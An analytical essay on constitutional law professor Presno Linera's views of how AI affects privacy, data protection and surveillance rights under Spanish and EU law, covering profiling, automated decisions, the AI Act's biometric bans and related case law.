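# Miguel Ángel Presno Linera on AI, privacy, data protection and surveillance

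## The rights at stake and how Presno Linera reads them

Miguel Ángel Presno Linera is professor of constitutional law at the University of Oviedo, in Spain. Since 2022 he has published a book and several articles on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects fundamental rights, including the rights to privacy and data protection. He takes his concepts from a general theory of fundamental rights under the Spanish Constitution that he and five colleagues published in 2004.

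Presno Linera makes most of his argument in three texts. The most systematic is his article *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2022), which goes through the general theory heading by heading and considers what AI changes under each. His book *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2022) examines individual rights before turning to the theory. Section 2 of its second chapter (pages 37 to 52) covers privacy, one's own image, data protection and the secrecy of communications. Gulías Piñeiro (2024), in a review also titled *Derechos Fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, identifies its main concerns: control of personal data through consent and transparency, the power to decide who sees one's image, and limits on mass intrusion into communications. The third text, *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea* (2023), follows the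 EU's AI Act while it was still a draft.

### Article 18 and its European counterparts

Article 18 of the Spanish Constitution of 1978 has four paragraphs. The first guarantees honour (roughly, reputation), personal and family privacy, and control of one's own image. The second makes the home inviolable, so nobody may enter or search it without the occupant's consent or a court order, unless someone is committing a crime there at the time. The third protects the secrecy of communications, naming post, telegraph and telephone as examples, and only a court may lift that protection. The fourth requires the legislature to "limit the use of computing" to guarantee citizens' honour and privacy and "the full exercise of their rights".

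None of article 18's four paragraphs mentions personal data. The Constitutional Court filled this gap, most fully in judgment 292/2000, where it derived a separate fundamental right to data protection from article 18.4. Privacy in the strict sense covers what people keep from others, while the right to data protection gives them power over any of their personal data, intimate or not. Article 18 protects companies only in part. In the case law that Presno Linera collects, the Court has recognised companies' rights to honour and to the inviolability of their premises but has denied them a right to privacy.

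The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has had the force of a treaty since 2009, treats privacy and data protection as separate rights. Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data. Anyone who processes it must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another basis in law. People may see and correct their data, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. Under Article 52(1), any restriction of these rights must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be a necessary and proportionate way to serve a public interest that the Union recognises or to protect other people's rights.

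Two EU regulations turn these principles into detailed rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person and nearly everything an organisation can do with it, from collection to erasure. Each use needs a legal ground. Stricter rules apply to biometric identifiers and to data on health, political opinions, religion or sexual life, and article 22 restricts fully automated decisions. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work in most cases. High-risk systems must be tested, documented and overseen by humans. For some other systems, people must only be told that they are dealing with a machine.

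### Object and content

Presno Linera's method begins by distinguishing the object of a right from its content. The object is whatever the right guarantees, and the content is the set of legal powers and duties through which people and authorities defend that object. Everyday talk of "the right to privacy" does not separate the two.

For Presno Linera, the object of the right to privacy is an area of life in which people can behave in very different ways and public authorities may not steer their choices. A person may, for example, tell a friend about an illness but hide it from an employer. He calls this kind of right a guarantee of possibilities. The rights protecting the home and private communications have a different kind of object, a duty on public authorities to stay out. The Constitution prohibits the intrusion itself, so it doesn't matter what the occupant or caller is doing. Article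 18 contains both kinds of right.

For the individual, a right is a bundle of powers, which Presno Linera says can be constructed in three ways. The law can let people assert their freedom against interference by the state or third parties. It can forbid a particular use of public power, such as police phone tapping without a court order, and let the victim have any breach declared unconstitutional. Or it can require an authority, and sometimes a private party, to act for the holder of the right by passing a specific law, providing a service or making some good available. Authorities also have general duties to protect the right wherever their decisions affect it and not to breach it.

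He uses a right's object to identify the harm AI can do and its content to choose a remedy. For example, AI can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data, a risk he takes from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. People who don't know about the processing cannot correct or stop it, so the harm reaches the object of data protection. To protect people's control over their image and data, he proposes a general ban, with exceptions, on certain practices, above all real-time biometric identification in public places. For very sensitive data, such as political opinions, he wants a specific and especially protective statute, which he treats as something the state owes the right's holder.

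The scheme comes from the 2004 book, which a note on the article's first page credits for all the general theory. His own contribution is to apply the scheme, and here the rights fit its categories a little less neatly than the theory suggests. Data protection looks like privacy when he describes it as a power to decide about one's data, and like the secrecy of communications when he calls for a ban. His conclusions don't seem to depend on which description is right.

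### The two dimensions, and which of them AI changes

On this theory, every fundamental right has a subjective and an objective dimension. The distinction goes back to the *Lüth* judgment of 1958, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that fundamental rights are both claims against the state and objective norms that influence every branch of law. Spain's Constitutional Court adopted the same view in its judgment 25/1981. The subjective dimension of privacy allows a particular person to make a claim, for example to stop an official from reading her messages. The objective dimension binds parliament when it legislates, a ministry when it chooses software and a judge when she interprets a statute, even if no one has complained.

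Presno Linera's central claim is that AI, "at least in its current state", does not essentially transform the subjective dimension, and may even help people make fuller use of their rights. He argues that AI's profound effect is on the objective dimension.

His best evidence is the Constitutional Court's judgment 76/2019. In 2018 the Spanish parliament amended the electoral law to let parties collect personal data on people's political opinions if they offered "adequate guarantees", but it didn't define those guarantees. The Court struck the provision down. It held that the legislature must adapt the protection of personal data to the circumstances, with stricter requirements and specific safeguards where necessary. It found three separate breaches of article 18.4, read together with article 53.1, which obliges the legislature to respect the essential content of fundamental rights. All three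 arose because the statute was insufficient, and only the legislature could correct them. The case shows what the objective dimension means in practice. The state had failed in its own duty to protect, so no voter had to show that a party had misused her data.

In *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales* (Aba, Balaguer and colleagues, 2025), seven constitutional scholars, including Presno Linera, answer the same six questions about AI and fundamental rights. He repeats the claim almost word for word and spells out what the objective dimension now requires. He says authorities should assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system, as article 27 of the AI Act provides, and should teach the public enough about AI to make democratic control possible. He also says the legislature should revise the statutes that develop fundamental rights,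 and that there should be a new instrument to guarantee them. The 2022 article had already extended the objective dimension to relations between private parties. It argued that employers should tell workers before introducing AI tools that affect them, and that consumers should have means to resist commercial surveillance.

The first half of the claim, that the subjective dimension is essentially unchanged, holds up well enough on paper. A person whose privacy an AI system invades has the same powers as before, and the courts need no new concept to recognise the injury. But in the 2022 article Presno Linera also writes that if people are unaware of certain processing and cannot access, correct or cancel the data, they no longer have any power over the data and no genuine fundamental right protects it. In the survey he adds that AI systems train on enormous quantities of data, mostly without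 the consent or even the knowledge of the people concerned. Together, these remarks imply that AI can deprive the subjective dimension of effect in practice while leaving it intact in law. The two positions are compatible only if "essentially unchanged" refers to the legal design of the right. That reading makes the claim sound but modest, and it explains why he puts so much weight on the state's duty to protect, since people who cannot use their individual powers need someone else to make those powers usable.

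Presno Linera wrote his qualification about AI's current state in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and kept it in 2025. He evidently does not think generative AI has crossed the threshold he has in mind, but he does not say what that threshold is.

Others in the survey share his starting point but have different concerns. Mario Hernández Ramos, of the Complutense University of Madrid, thought existing theory was still adequate, but limited that judgement to narrow AI and pointed to the power of large technology companies, since rights designed for use against the state are awkward to use against them. Later that year, in *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en el Derecho*, Hernández Ramos (2025) allowed for greater change, saying that AI may force constitutional lawyers to reinterpret, modify or even ignore classic categories, and to create new ones. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, of the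 University of Valencia, also relies on the objective dimension. He argues that lawyers must weigh the mass effect of algorithms as well as individual cases, and warns against using data protection as a wildcard wherever specific legislation is missing. That warning applies to parts of Presno Linera's argument, which relies on data protection for many of its examples, though his call for specific statutes partly answers it.

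### The precautionary reading of article 18.4

The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a possible serious harm before science has settled how likely it is. Presno Linera believes the Spanish Constitution already contains this principle. In 2022 he made the point in one sentence, where he also wrote that precaution guides EU legislation and should be central to any framework for AI. He took that statement from a European Parliament resolution of 20 October 2020, which he quotes a few pages later.

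Presno Linera gave a fuller version a year later. He starts from the draft AI Act, which adapts its rules to the level of risk and bans practices whose risk is unacceptable. He regards this as an application of the precautionary principle. He says the principle is "already present" in article 18.4 because that paragraph requires the law to limit computing to guarantee honour, privacy and the full exercise of rights. He then cites Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics and its 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI to show that the EU follows the same principle.

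The wording of 18.4 gives him some support. The duty it creates applies before any injury occurs, covers a technology in general, and has a protective purpose. The closing reference to the full exercise of rights also extends it well beyond privacy, which matters for a technology that affects so many rights at once. 18.4 is stronger in one respect than precaution as usually understood, because it obliges the legislature to act, whereas the principle only allows it to.

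Article 18.4 does not mention uncertainty, which is what distinguishes precaution from ordinary prevention. A legislature can comply with it by limiting a use of computers known to be harmful, without any precautionary reasoning. The European Commission's communication of 2 February 2000, which Presno Linera summarises in a note to this passage, requires authorities to identify the potentially negative effects, evaluate the available scientific data and determine the degree of scientific uncertainty before they invoke the precautionary principle. They should also consider the consequences of doing nothing and involve interested parties. The resulting measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier ones and open to revision as the science develops. The Commission adds that precaution can never justify an arbitrary decision.

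Article 18.4 contains none of this, and he does not apply the three conditions to it or to any AI system in the passage. According to his own summary, the EC Treaty expressly mentioned the principle only for the environment, and practice had extended it to consumer policy and to human, animal and plant health. Applying it to privacy extends it further. Scientists can at least try to measure hazards in those earlier fields, but much of the dispute over privacy is normative. If a public body collects data without a legal basis, it breaches the right however small the measurable harm, and no study of probabilities is needed to establish the breach.

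The argument holds in a narrower form: Article 18.4 requires the legislature to restrict computing before harm occurs, and a precautionary policy is one lawful way to do so. The article does not specify how much restriction is justified when the evidence is weak. Presno Linera uses proportionality to answer that question. In assessing VioGén, the police tool that estimates the danger facing women who report gender violence, he finds its effects on the suspect's rights suitable, necessary and proportionate. He adds that a rigorous judgement would need more information about the tool's method than the Interior Ministry provides.

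### The Charter and the Parliament's resolutions

That proportionality test is close to the one in article 52(1) of the Charter, yet the Charter plays a small part in these articles, and Presno Linera does not build his account of privacy on its articles 7 and 8. The 2022 article mentions the Charter only in a quotation from the Parliament's resolution of October 2020. The 2023 article mentions it in passing, as a standard that the AI Act's general principles and its rules on high-risk systems should respect.

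Presno Linera relies far more on the European Parliament's resolutions. The 2022 article cites five of them and draws repeatedly on the one of 3 May 2022 on AI in the digital age, often for a paragraph at a time. The resolutions supply much of his material on children's privacy, bias, health care and the duties of developers. They express the Parliament's political position and are not binding, which fits poorly with his main demand that AI be governed by law. Pérez García (2023), in a review that shares the book's title, *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, quotes the book's call to subject AI to legal provisions "and not merely to ethical dictates". His reliance on the resolutions is largely explained by timing, since in 2022 the AI Act was still a proposal and they were the fullest European statements available. By the 2025 survey he was citing the articles of the finished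 regulation.

The choice of sources still has a legal drawback. A Spanish statute on data must satisfy article 18 of the Constitution, and judgment 76/2019 shows that the Constitutional Court will enforce it. But Spanish courts cannot set aside the AI Act, an EU regulation, for conflicting with the Constitution. If one of the Act's exceptions permits too much surveillance, the challenge has to go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which would apply the privacy standards in articles 7, 8 and 52(1) of the Charter.

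## Profiling, inferred data and automated decisions

### How people lose control of their data

According to Presno Linera, data protection gives people a power of disposal over their data, but AI can defeat that power even when a person has consented. Someone agrees to share two or three facts that seem irrelevant, and the recipient combines them with a far larger set of data. This produces new data, which he calls "datos bebé" (baby data), that the person could not have foreseen and was never asked about.

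He gives no example at this point, but the 2025 survey by Aba and colleagues contains several. In his own answer, Presno Linera warns that systems used at work can process data about employees' emotional state and predict whether they will demonstrate, join a union or strike. An employee may therefore be scored on her likelihood of joining a union even if she has never mentioned one to her employer. Mario Hernández Ramos describes the same kind of inference when explaining hidden discrimination, pointing out that shoe size is harmless in itself but tends to reveal a person's sex.

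The GDPR should prevent much of this, because it requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and bars them from using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso doubts in the survey that this rule can work, because algorithms keep finding new correlations and nobody can predict the later uses. Hernández Ramos adds that consent matters less in this kind of mass reuse, since organisations can rely on other legal grounds. For example, the GDPR lets them process ordinary data to perform a contract or to pursue a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. This slightly weakens Presno Linera's account, which presents baby data as a failure of consent and transparency, because in many cases the organisation never needed consent. De Montalvo Jääskeläinen's *La protección de los datos personales en los tiempos de la IA* (2026) devotes a section to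 whether safeguards built mainly on informed consent still work for AI.

Inferred data has legal protection. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to declare their partners' names for publication online. Because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from the name, the Court applied the stricter rules for sensitive data. On that reasoning, a prediction about someone's health or politics can have the same protection as a direct statement. The harder problem is finding out that the prediction exists. Predictions are also harder to correct than facts such as an address, because a 70% probability that someone will miss a loan payment isn't false just because she pays on time.

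People can also lose control of their data through re-identification. An organisation may remove names from a set of records and treat the rest as anonymous, but a date of birth, a postcode and a few other details may fit only one person. Anyone with a second set of records that includes names can then match the two. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that fifteen demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly in any dataset. Presno Linera raises this risk, drawing on the Commission's White Paper. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so a person whose records have left its scope has no right to see or erase them, and may not learn that someone has linked them to her again.

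Presno Linera concludes from these two mechanisms that people who cannot see or correct the processing of their data have lost their power of disposal over it, and with it any genuine right. This is a persuasive description of what happens to people, but it overstates the law, because the organisation still owes them information and a regulator can act without a complaint. His argument best supports placing duties on those who process data.

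### Judgment 76/2019 and voters' political opinions

Spain's Constitutional Court has set out what those duties require of the legislature when the data concern political opinions. In judgment 76/2019 of 22 May 2019, on a challenge brought by the Ombudsman, it annulled the first paragraph of article 58 bis of the electoral law. That paragraph placed parties' collection of such data in the public interest if they offered "adequate guarantees", which it did not define. The drafters had a model in recital 56 of the GDPR, which accepts that parties may compile such data in the public interest if appropriate safeguards exist.

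Presno Linera mentions the three breaches of article 18.4 without listing them. They were these:

- The statute did not identify the purpose of the collection. It referred to the public interest in general terms, so nobody could judge whether a particular use was necessary.
- It did not set the limits and conditions of the interference. Voters could not tell what parties might collect or what they might do with it.
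- It did not contain the safeguards it demanded. It required adequate guarantees and left others to decide what they were.

The third breach matters most for his argument. The Court held that the statute authorising the processing had to contain the safeguards itself, and that neither the GDPR's general rules nor a later measure by a regulator could fill the gap. The Spanish Data Protection Agency had issued a circular in March 2019 that barred parties from using AI or mass data processing to infer a person's ideology from other data. The circular was a sensible answer to the problem of baby data, but the Constitution reserves the task of setting such safeguards for the legislature.

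This is why Presno Linera treats the case as authority for specific legislation. In the survey by Aba and colleagues, he applies the idea to AI in elections. He wants the electoral law to state which AI practices are allowed, which are infringements or crimes, and what powers the electoral authorities have to keep the process transparent and fair.

Cotino Hueso makes a similar demand of the administration. He notes that courts in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Slovakia and Wales have stopped automated systems because the legislation behind them was inadequate. He adds that other countries have struck down rules with far more safeguards than those governing mass data processing by Spain's tax agency, social security treasury and labour inspectorate.

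The judgment has limits as a precedent for AI. It concerned a statute that permitted a sensitive use of data, so it does not show that the legislature must pass a special law for every system that profiles people. The Court also left the rest of article 58 bis in place. The article's second paragraph still lets parties use personal data from websites and other public sources for political activities during an election period. Parties may be able to use such data to infer opinions that voters have never stated. The GDPR restricts these inferences, but the electoral law contains no safeguard written for them.

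### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies whether or not anyone has objected.

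An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. It may use sensitive data in the decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require further safeguards. Separate articles on information and access require the organisation to give people meaningful information about the decision's logic and likely consequences.

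Presno Linera says little about article 22 of the GDPR. His 2022 text quotes the regulation's definition of profiling in a footnote, along with its rules on sensitive data and criminal records, but never cites article 22. In the survey by Aba and colleagues, his answers on the theory of rights and on possible new guarantees rely on the AI Act, while other contributors discuss article 22. Hernández Ramos bases the article on human dignity and autonomy. He argues that people must not be reduced to a set of parameters and that a machine should never convict someone of a serious crime on its own. Ana Aba Catoira, of the University of A Coruña, treats the article mainly as a transparency rule.

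The two reviews of the book do not mention article 22 either, though they show that the book deals with automated decisions. Presno Linera examines algorithms that grant, refuse or withdraw public benefits, according to Gulías Piñeiro, who lists social protection, non-discrimination, dignity and access to the courts among the rights at risk. Pérez García reports that Presno Linera considers explainability indispensable, because people need to know how a system weighs data and reaches its conclusions, as well as what data it holds.

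### The ban he proposed in 2022

Presno Linera suggests, in a single sentence, that the law could prohibit public authorities from using AI systems that work from certain known or predicted personal characteristics where the decision rests solely on automated processing. He connects this ban to personal liberty and effective judicial protection, not to data protection, and offers no analysis of article 22.

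The sentence seems to combine two existing texts. The 2021 draft of the AI Act used almost the same phrase about known or predicted characteristics in its ban on social scoring by public authorities, and the condition about solely automated processing matches article 22. His version is stricter than article 22 in one way, because he mentions no exceptions. Neither a statute nor the person's consent could authorise the decision. That makes sense for rights such as liberty, which people shouldn't have to trade for a faster procedure. The word "predicted" also usefully brings baby data within the ban.

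Presno Linera's ban would have practical consequences in Spain. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 allows public bodies to act by wholly electronic means, without an official directly involved, provided they name the body responsible for programming, supervising and auditing the system. Presno Linera quotes the tax agency's plan for 2020 to 2023, in which the agency promised to finish automating its procedures with the help of AI. He responds by asking for judicial control. His ban would go further than that where the agency used personal traits to decide a case, but it would not affect a system that only checks whether a form arrived on time.

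The ban would also cover the work of police and criminal courts, which article 22 does not reach because Directive 2016/680 governs it instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of that directive prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects or other significant effects on a person, but lets national law authorise them if it provides safeguards, including human intervention. Presno Linera's version would remove that option. The final AI Act contains a narrower ban, on systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It permits tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

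His ban does not cover private companies, although banks, insurers and employers make many of the decisions that affect people most. He asks for milder protections for consumers, who should know when they are dealing with AI and have some form of human review available.

### The weakness of "solely"

Both article 22 and Presno Linera's ban depend on the word "solely". If an official reads the system's output and signs the decision, the authority can argue that the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. European data protection regulators say the human involvement must be meaningful, which means that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must actually consider the case. That is the right test, but it is hard to apply from outside. For example, police officers could raise the risk score given by VioGén, their tool for gender violence cases,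 but a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The figure could mean that the tool was usually right or that officers rarely questioned it.

In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice narrowed the loophole. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

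The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

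Applied to Presno Linera's ban, this reading would stop one public body from producing a risk score that another routinely adopts. But an authority can still say that its staff weigh the score with other evidence, and to challenge this, the person affected would need figures on how often staff depart from the score. Part of the reasoning in *SCHUFA* also depends on the involvement of two separate organisations, so it is less clear how far the ruling helps when the same body calculates the score and takes the decision. The case also concerned the GDPR, not the directive for police and criminal courts.

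*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerns what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her credit as insufficient. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Showing how far different data about her would have changed the outcome might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

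This is close to the explainability that Presno Linera asks for in his book, and it restores part of the power of disposal that he thought lost, because a person who knows which facts counted can challenge them. But the Court was interpreting a right of access that specifically covers decisions under article 22. If human involvement takes a decision outside that article, this particular right to an explanation may not apply.

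A better rule would depend on how much the system influenced the decision. Presno Linera quotes a model for this, although he does not use it to amend his ban. Under article 9 of Portugal's 2021 charter of digital rights, authorities and companies must notify people of decisions made using algorithms that significantly affect them, and those decisions must be open to appeal and audit. The article does not use the word "solely", and in the survey by Aba and colleagues, Cotino Hueso identifies the same wider approach in Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights and in the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

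The EU's Directive 2024/2831 on platform work, which member states had to transpose by 2 December 2026, already covers systems that take or support decisions about workers. It also forbids platforms to process personal data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as the right to join a union. Presno Linera cites the directive and agrees with the labour lawyer Adrián Todolí that such protection should extend to every company that uses automated monitoring or decisions. This 2025 position is broader and more useful than the ban he proposed in 2022.

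### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Three of the changes are directly relevant to this argument.

The proposal would replace article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. The three cases would stay the same, but the contract exception would be easier to use, because a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it equally well. For example, a lender would no longer have to show that it needed to automate its refusals. The change would affect public authorities less, because they usually rely on a statute.

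Under another proposed change, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if someone else could do so. The Commission presents this as codifying recent case law. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), the Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. But a general rule would let more data circulate outside the GDPR, which is where the re-identification risk described in the White Paper begins. The proposal would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI with personal data, subject to safeguards and a right to object. Consent would then play an even smaller part than in Presno Linera's account.

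In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advise the EU institutions on data protection, urged the legislators not to adopt the new definition of personal data. Parliament and the Council had not yet settled their positions. The changes take effect only if both approve a common text. Until then, article 22 and the present definition continue to apply.

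## Biometric identification and mass surveillance

Presno Linera calls for a general ban to protect people's control over their image and data, and the one practice he names is real-time facial recognition in crowds. Most profiling uses data that people have handed over or left behind online, but facial recognition uses their faces, which they show to everyone they pass and cannot replace if someone misuses the data.

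### From a face to a match

A facial recognition system finds a face in a picture, measures its features and turns the measurements into a set of numbers called a template. Two pictures of the same person give similar templates but rarely identical ones, because light, angle and age change how a face looks. The software therefore scores the similarity of two templates and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but the system then misses more of the people it is meant to find. The constitutional lawyer Ridaura Martínez, in *Facial Recognition as a Security Tool*, stresses that the result is always a probability, so someone has to check it.

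Verification compares one face with one stored template, as when a phone's owner unlocks it or an airport gate checks a traveller against her passport. Identification compares one face with many templates to find out whose it is. To search a crowd for people on a list, the system has to make a template of everyone who walks past. EU law calls identification remote when people take no active part in it. Under the European Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices, this is still the case when a sign tells people about the cameras. Cotino Hueso (2025) examines the guidelines in detail in *¿Cuándo “no es no”?*.

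Under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only when specific technical processing allows a person to be uniquely identified or their identity to be confirmed. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Presno Linera quotes this rule in a note without discussing it. Jiménez López, Planchadell Gargallo and Villacampa Estiarte (2026), in *Análisis jurídico del uso de la inteligencia artificial en el reconocimiento*, describe a dispute over its scope. The Spanish Data Protection Agency used to hold that article 9 generally covered identification but not verification, but the European Data Protection Board, in its guidelines on police facial recognition, now treats both as processing of sensitive data. For police work, article 10 of Directive 2016/680 applies instead and requires the processing to be strictly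 necessary.

Searching a crowd for a few people means scanning everyone in it, as a Spanish case shows. The supermarket chain Mercadona wanted to scan faces at its entrances to detect two convicted robbers whom a court had barred from one of its shops. It argued that no processing took place, because the system took 0.3 seconds and deleted the data of anyone who did not match. In February 2021 the provincial court of Barcelona rejected this argument and refused permission. It held that the scan, however fast, breached every customer's privacy to serve a private interest.

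### A general ban with three exceptions

The ban that Presno Linera proposed in 2022 applies to real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. He adopts the exceptions in the Commission's draft AI Act of 21 April 2021, which allowed such identification where it was strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
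- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
- the detection, location, identification or prosecution of a person who has committed an offence of a certain seriousness, or is suspected of one.

Under the draft, an offence was serious enough if it was on the list used for the European arrest warrant and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. The list includes fraud and corruption as well as murder and terrorism, so the third exception was by far the widest. In any large city some suspects in such offences are always at large, so the police could have invoked this exception on almost any day. Presno Linera does not defend the three exceptions one by one.

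Presno Linera's ban may be wider than the Commission's, because the draft prohibited real-time identification only for law enforcement and his sentence leaves that condition out. Read literally, it would also stop a shopping centre from identifying customers by their faces. That would fit his reason for the ban, since people lose control of their image whoever owns the camera. But the exceptions are all police tasks, and he cites the Commission's article for them, so he may just have shortened the Commission's text.

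### From four prohibited practices to nine

The Commission's draft prohibited four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time identification by the police outside the three exceptions. Presno Linera explains in his 2023 article how the European Parliament changed this list on 14 June 2023. It kept all four, extended the ban on social scoring to private bodies and deleted every exception for real-time identification. It also added five bans:

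- biometric systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics;
- facial recognition databases built by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- systems that infer emotions in policing, border control, workplaces and schools;
- remote identification from recorded footage of public places, unless a court has authorised it and it is strictly necessary for a targeted search connected with a serious crime already committed;
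- systems that predict offences by profiling people or assessing their personality.

He doubted that the new list would last. On the deleted exceptions, he said only that it remained to be seen whether Parliament's version would survive. He thought governments were unlikely to give up predictive policing, and pointed to VioGén, a statistical tool that had assessed 770,944 cases of gender violence by the end of September 2023. VioGén is not, strictly speaking, AI, but he thought a total ban unlikely even if it became an AI system.

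In November 2023, Spain's government issued a decree creating a test environment for AI systems, but excluded systems that the EU intended to ban. Presno Linera notes that the decree used the list of prohibited systems, including its exceptions, that the Commission had drafted and the Council had endorsed, rather than the stricter list that the European Parliament had voted for five months earlier.

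Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Presno Linera commented on it before the text was public. He expected that the negotiators had weakened some of Parliament's changes, and thought real-time facial recognition and predictive policing were the uses most likely to be permitted again, under safeguards. He was predicting what governments would accept, and does not say whether he preferred Parliament's complete ban to the exceptions he had adopted a year earlier.

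### Article 5 as adopted

His prediction was correct. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement but restores the three exceptions in amended form. Cotino Hueso calls the result a "no, but yes". The first exception now covers victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and missing people of any age. The third now covers offences that are listed in the Act's own annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

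The exceptions apply only if a member state has passed a law that allows the police to use them. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if approval is refused they must stop and destroy the data. Each use must be limited in time, place and the people it covers, and under the Commission's guidelines the area should be smaller than a whole city.

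These conditions are serious and would rule out permanent scanning of everyone in a city centre. But the authority approves each use of a system, not its installation. A city could therefore install the cameras and software for emergencies, then use them for other purposes if a later law allowed it.

The ban does not cover private use. A supermarket that looks for known shoplifters, or a stadium that looks for banned fans, is using a high-risk system under the Act. Cotino Hueso warns that this classification does not make the use lawful, because the operator still needs a legal basis under data protection law, which Mercadona did not have.

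Identification after the event is also high-risk and not prohibited. Article 26(10) of the Act replaced Parliament's proposed ban with a milder rule. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or administrative authority for permission within 48 hours. They need no permission for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. This exemption matters a great deal in practice because identifying an unknown person in security footage is an obvious use of the technology.

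Spanish police already do this with a system called ABIS, which Ridaura Martínez says can check within seconds whether a face is in police records. She considers the risk lower than in live surveillance because the search follows an offence, but she criticises the lack of detailed rules on how police obtain the images and how long they keep them. Jiménez López and colleagues make a similar complaint about Organic Law 7/2021, whose article on sensitive data largely copies the EU directive instead of adding the detail it was supposed to. They want a new organic law, based on article 18.4 of the Constitution, that would regulate police databases, list the offences that justify a search and set standards of reliability. They also cite a 2016 judgment in which Spain's Supreme Court accepted facial comparison as useful in an investigation but hesitated to treat it as full proof.

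The distinction between live and later identification makes sense for policing, because only a live match lets officers stop someone on the spot, but it makes less sense for privacy. With enough stored footage, police can reconstruct a person's movements over several months, which may reveal more than one live match. Presno Linera's 2022 proposal has the same weakness, because it covers only real-time systems although the control he wants to protect does not depend on when the search takes place.

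### Surveillance of protest

Separately from his proposed ban, Presno Linera discusses protest under the freedoms of expression and assembly and describes two dangers. Personal information on social media could be used to track and identify people, and to classify individuals or groups automatically when someone calls a demonstration. Algorithms that predict conflict and protest could also, "in theory", help the authorities prevent a demonstration by arresting certain people before they gather.

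Tracking can deter people from protesting. A civil servant who expects the police to record her face at a march may stay at home, even if nobody intends to punish her. Predicting a protest and arresting people early would stop it whether or not anyone was afraid. Presno Linera gives no example of either, and his remedies do not fully address them. He suggests that people should be able to use AI to exercise their freedom of assembly. His proposed ban on real-time identification would keep facial recognition away from most marches, but it would not affect the social media analysis he actually describes.

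The European Court of Human Rights decided a case of this kind, *Glukhin v. Russia*, on 4 July 2023. Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. He said they had used facial recognition to identify him from the pictures and, a few days later, live cameras to find and arrest him in the metro. The government did not deny this, and the Court accepted his account. A Russian court had fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

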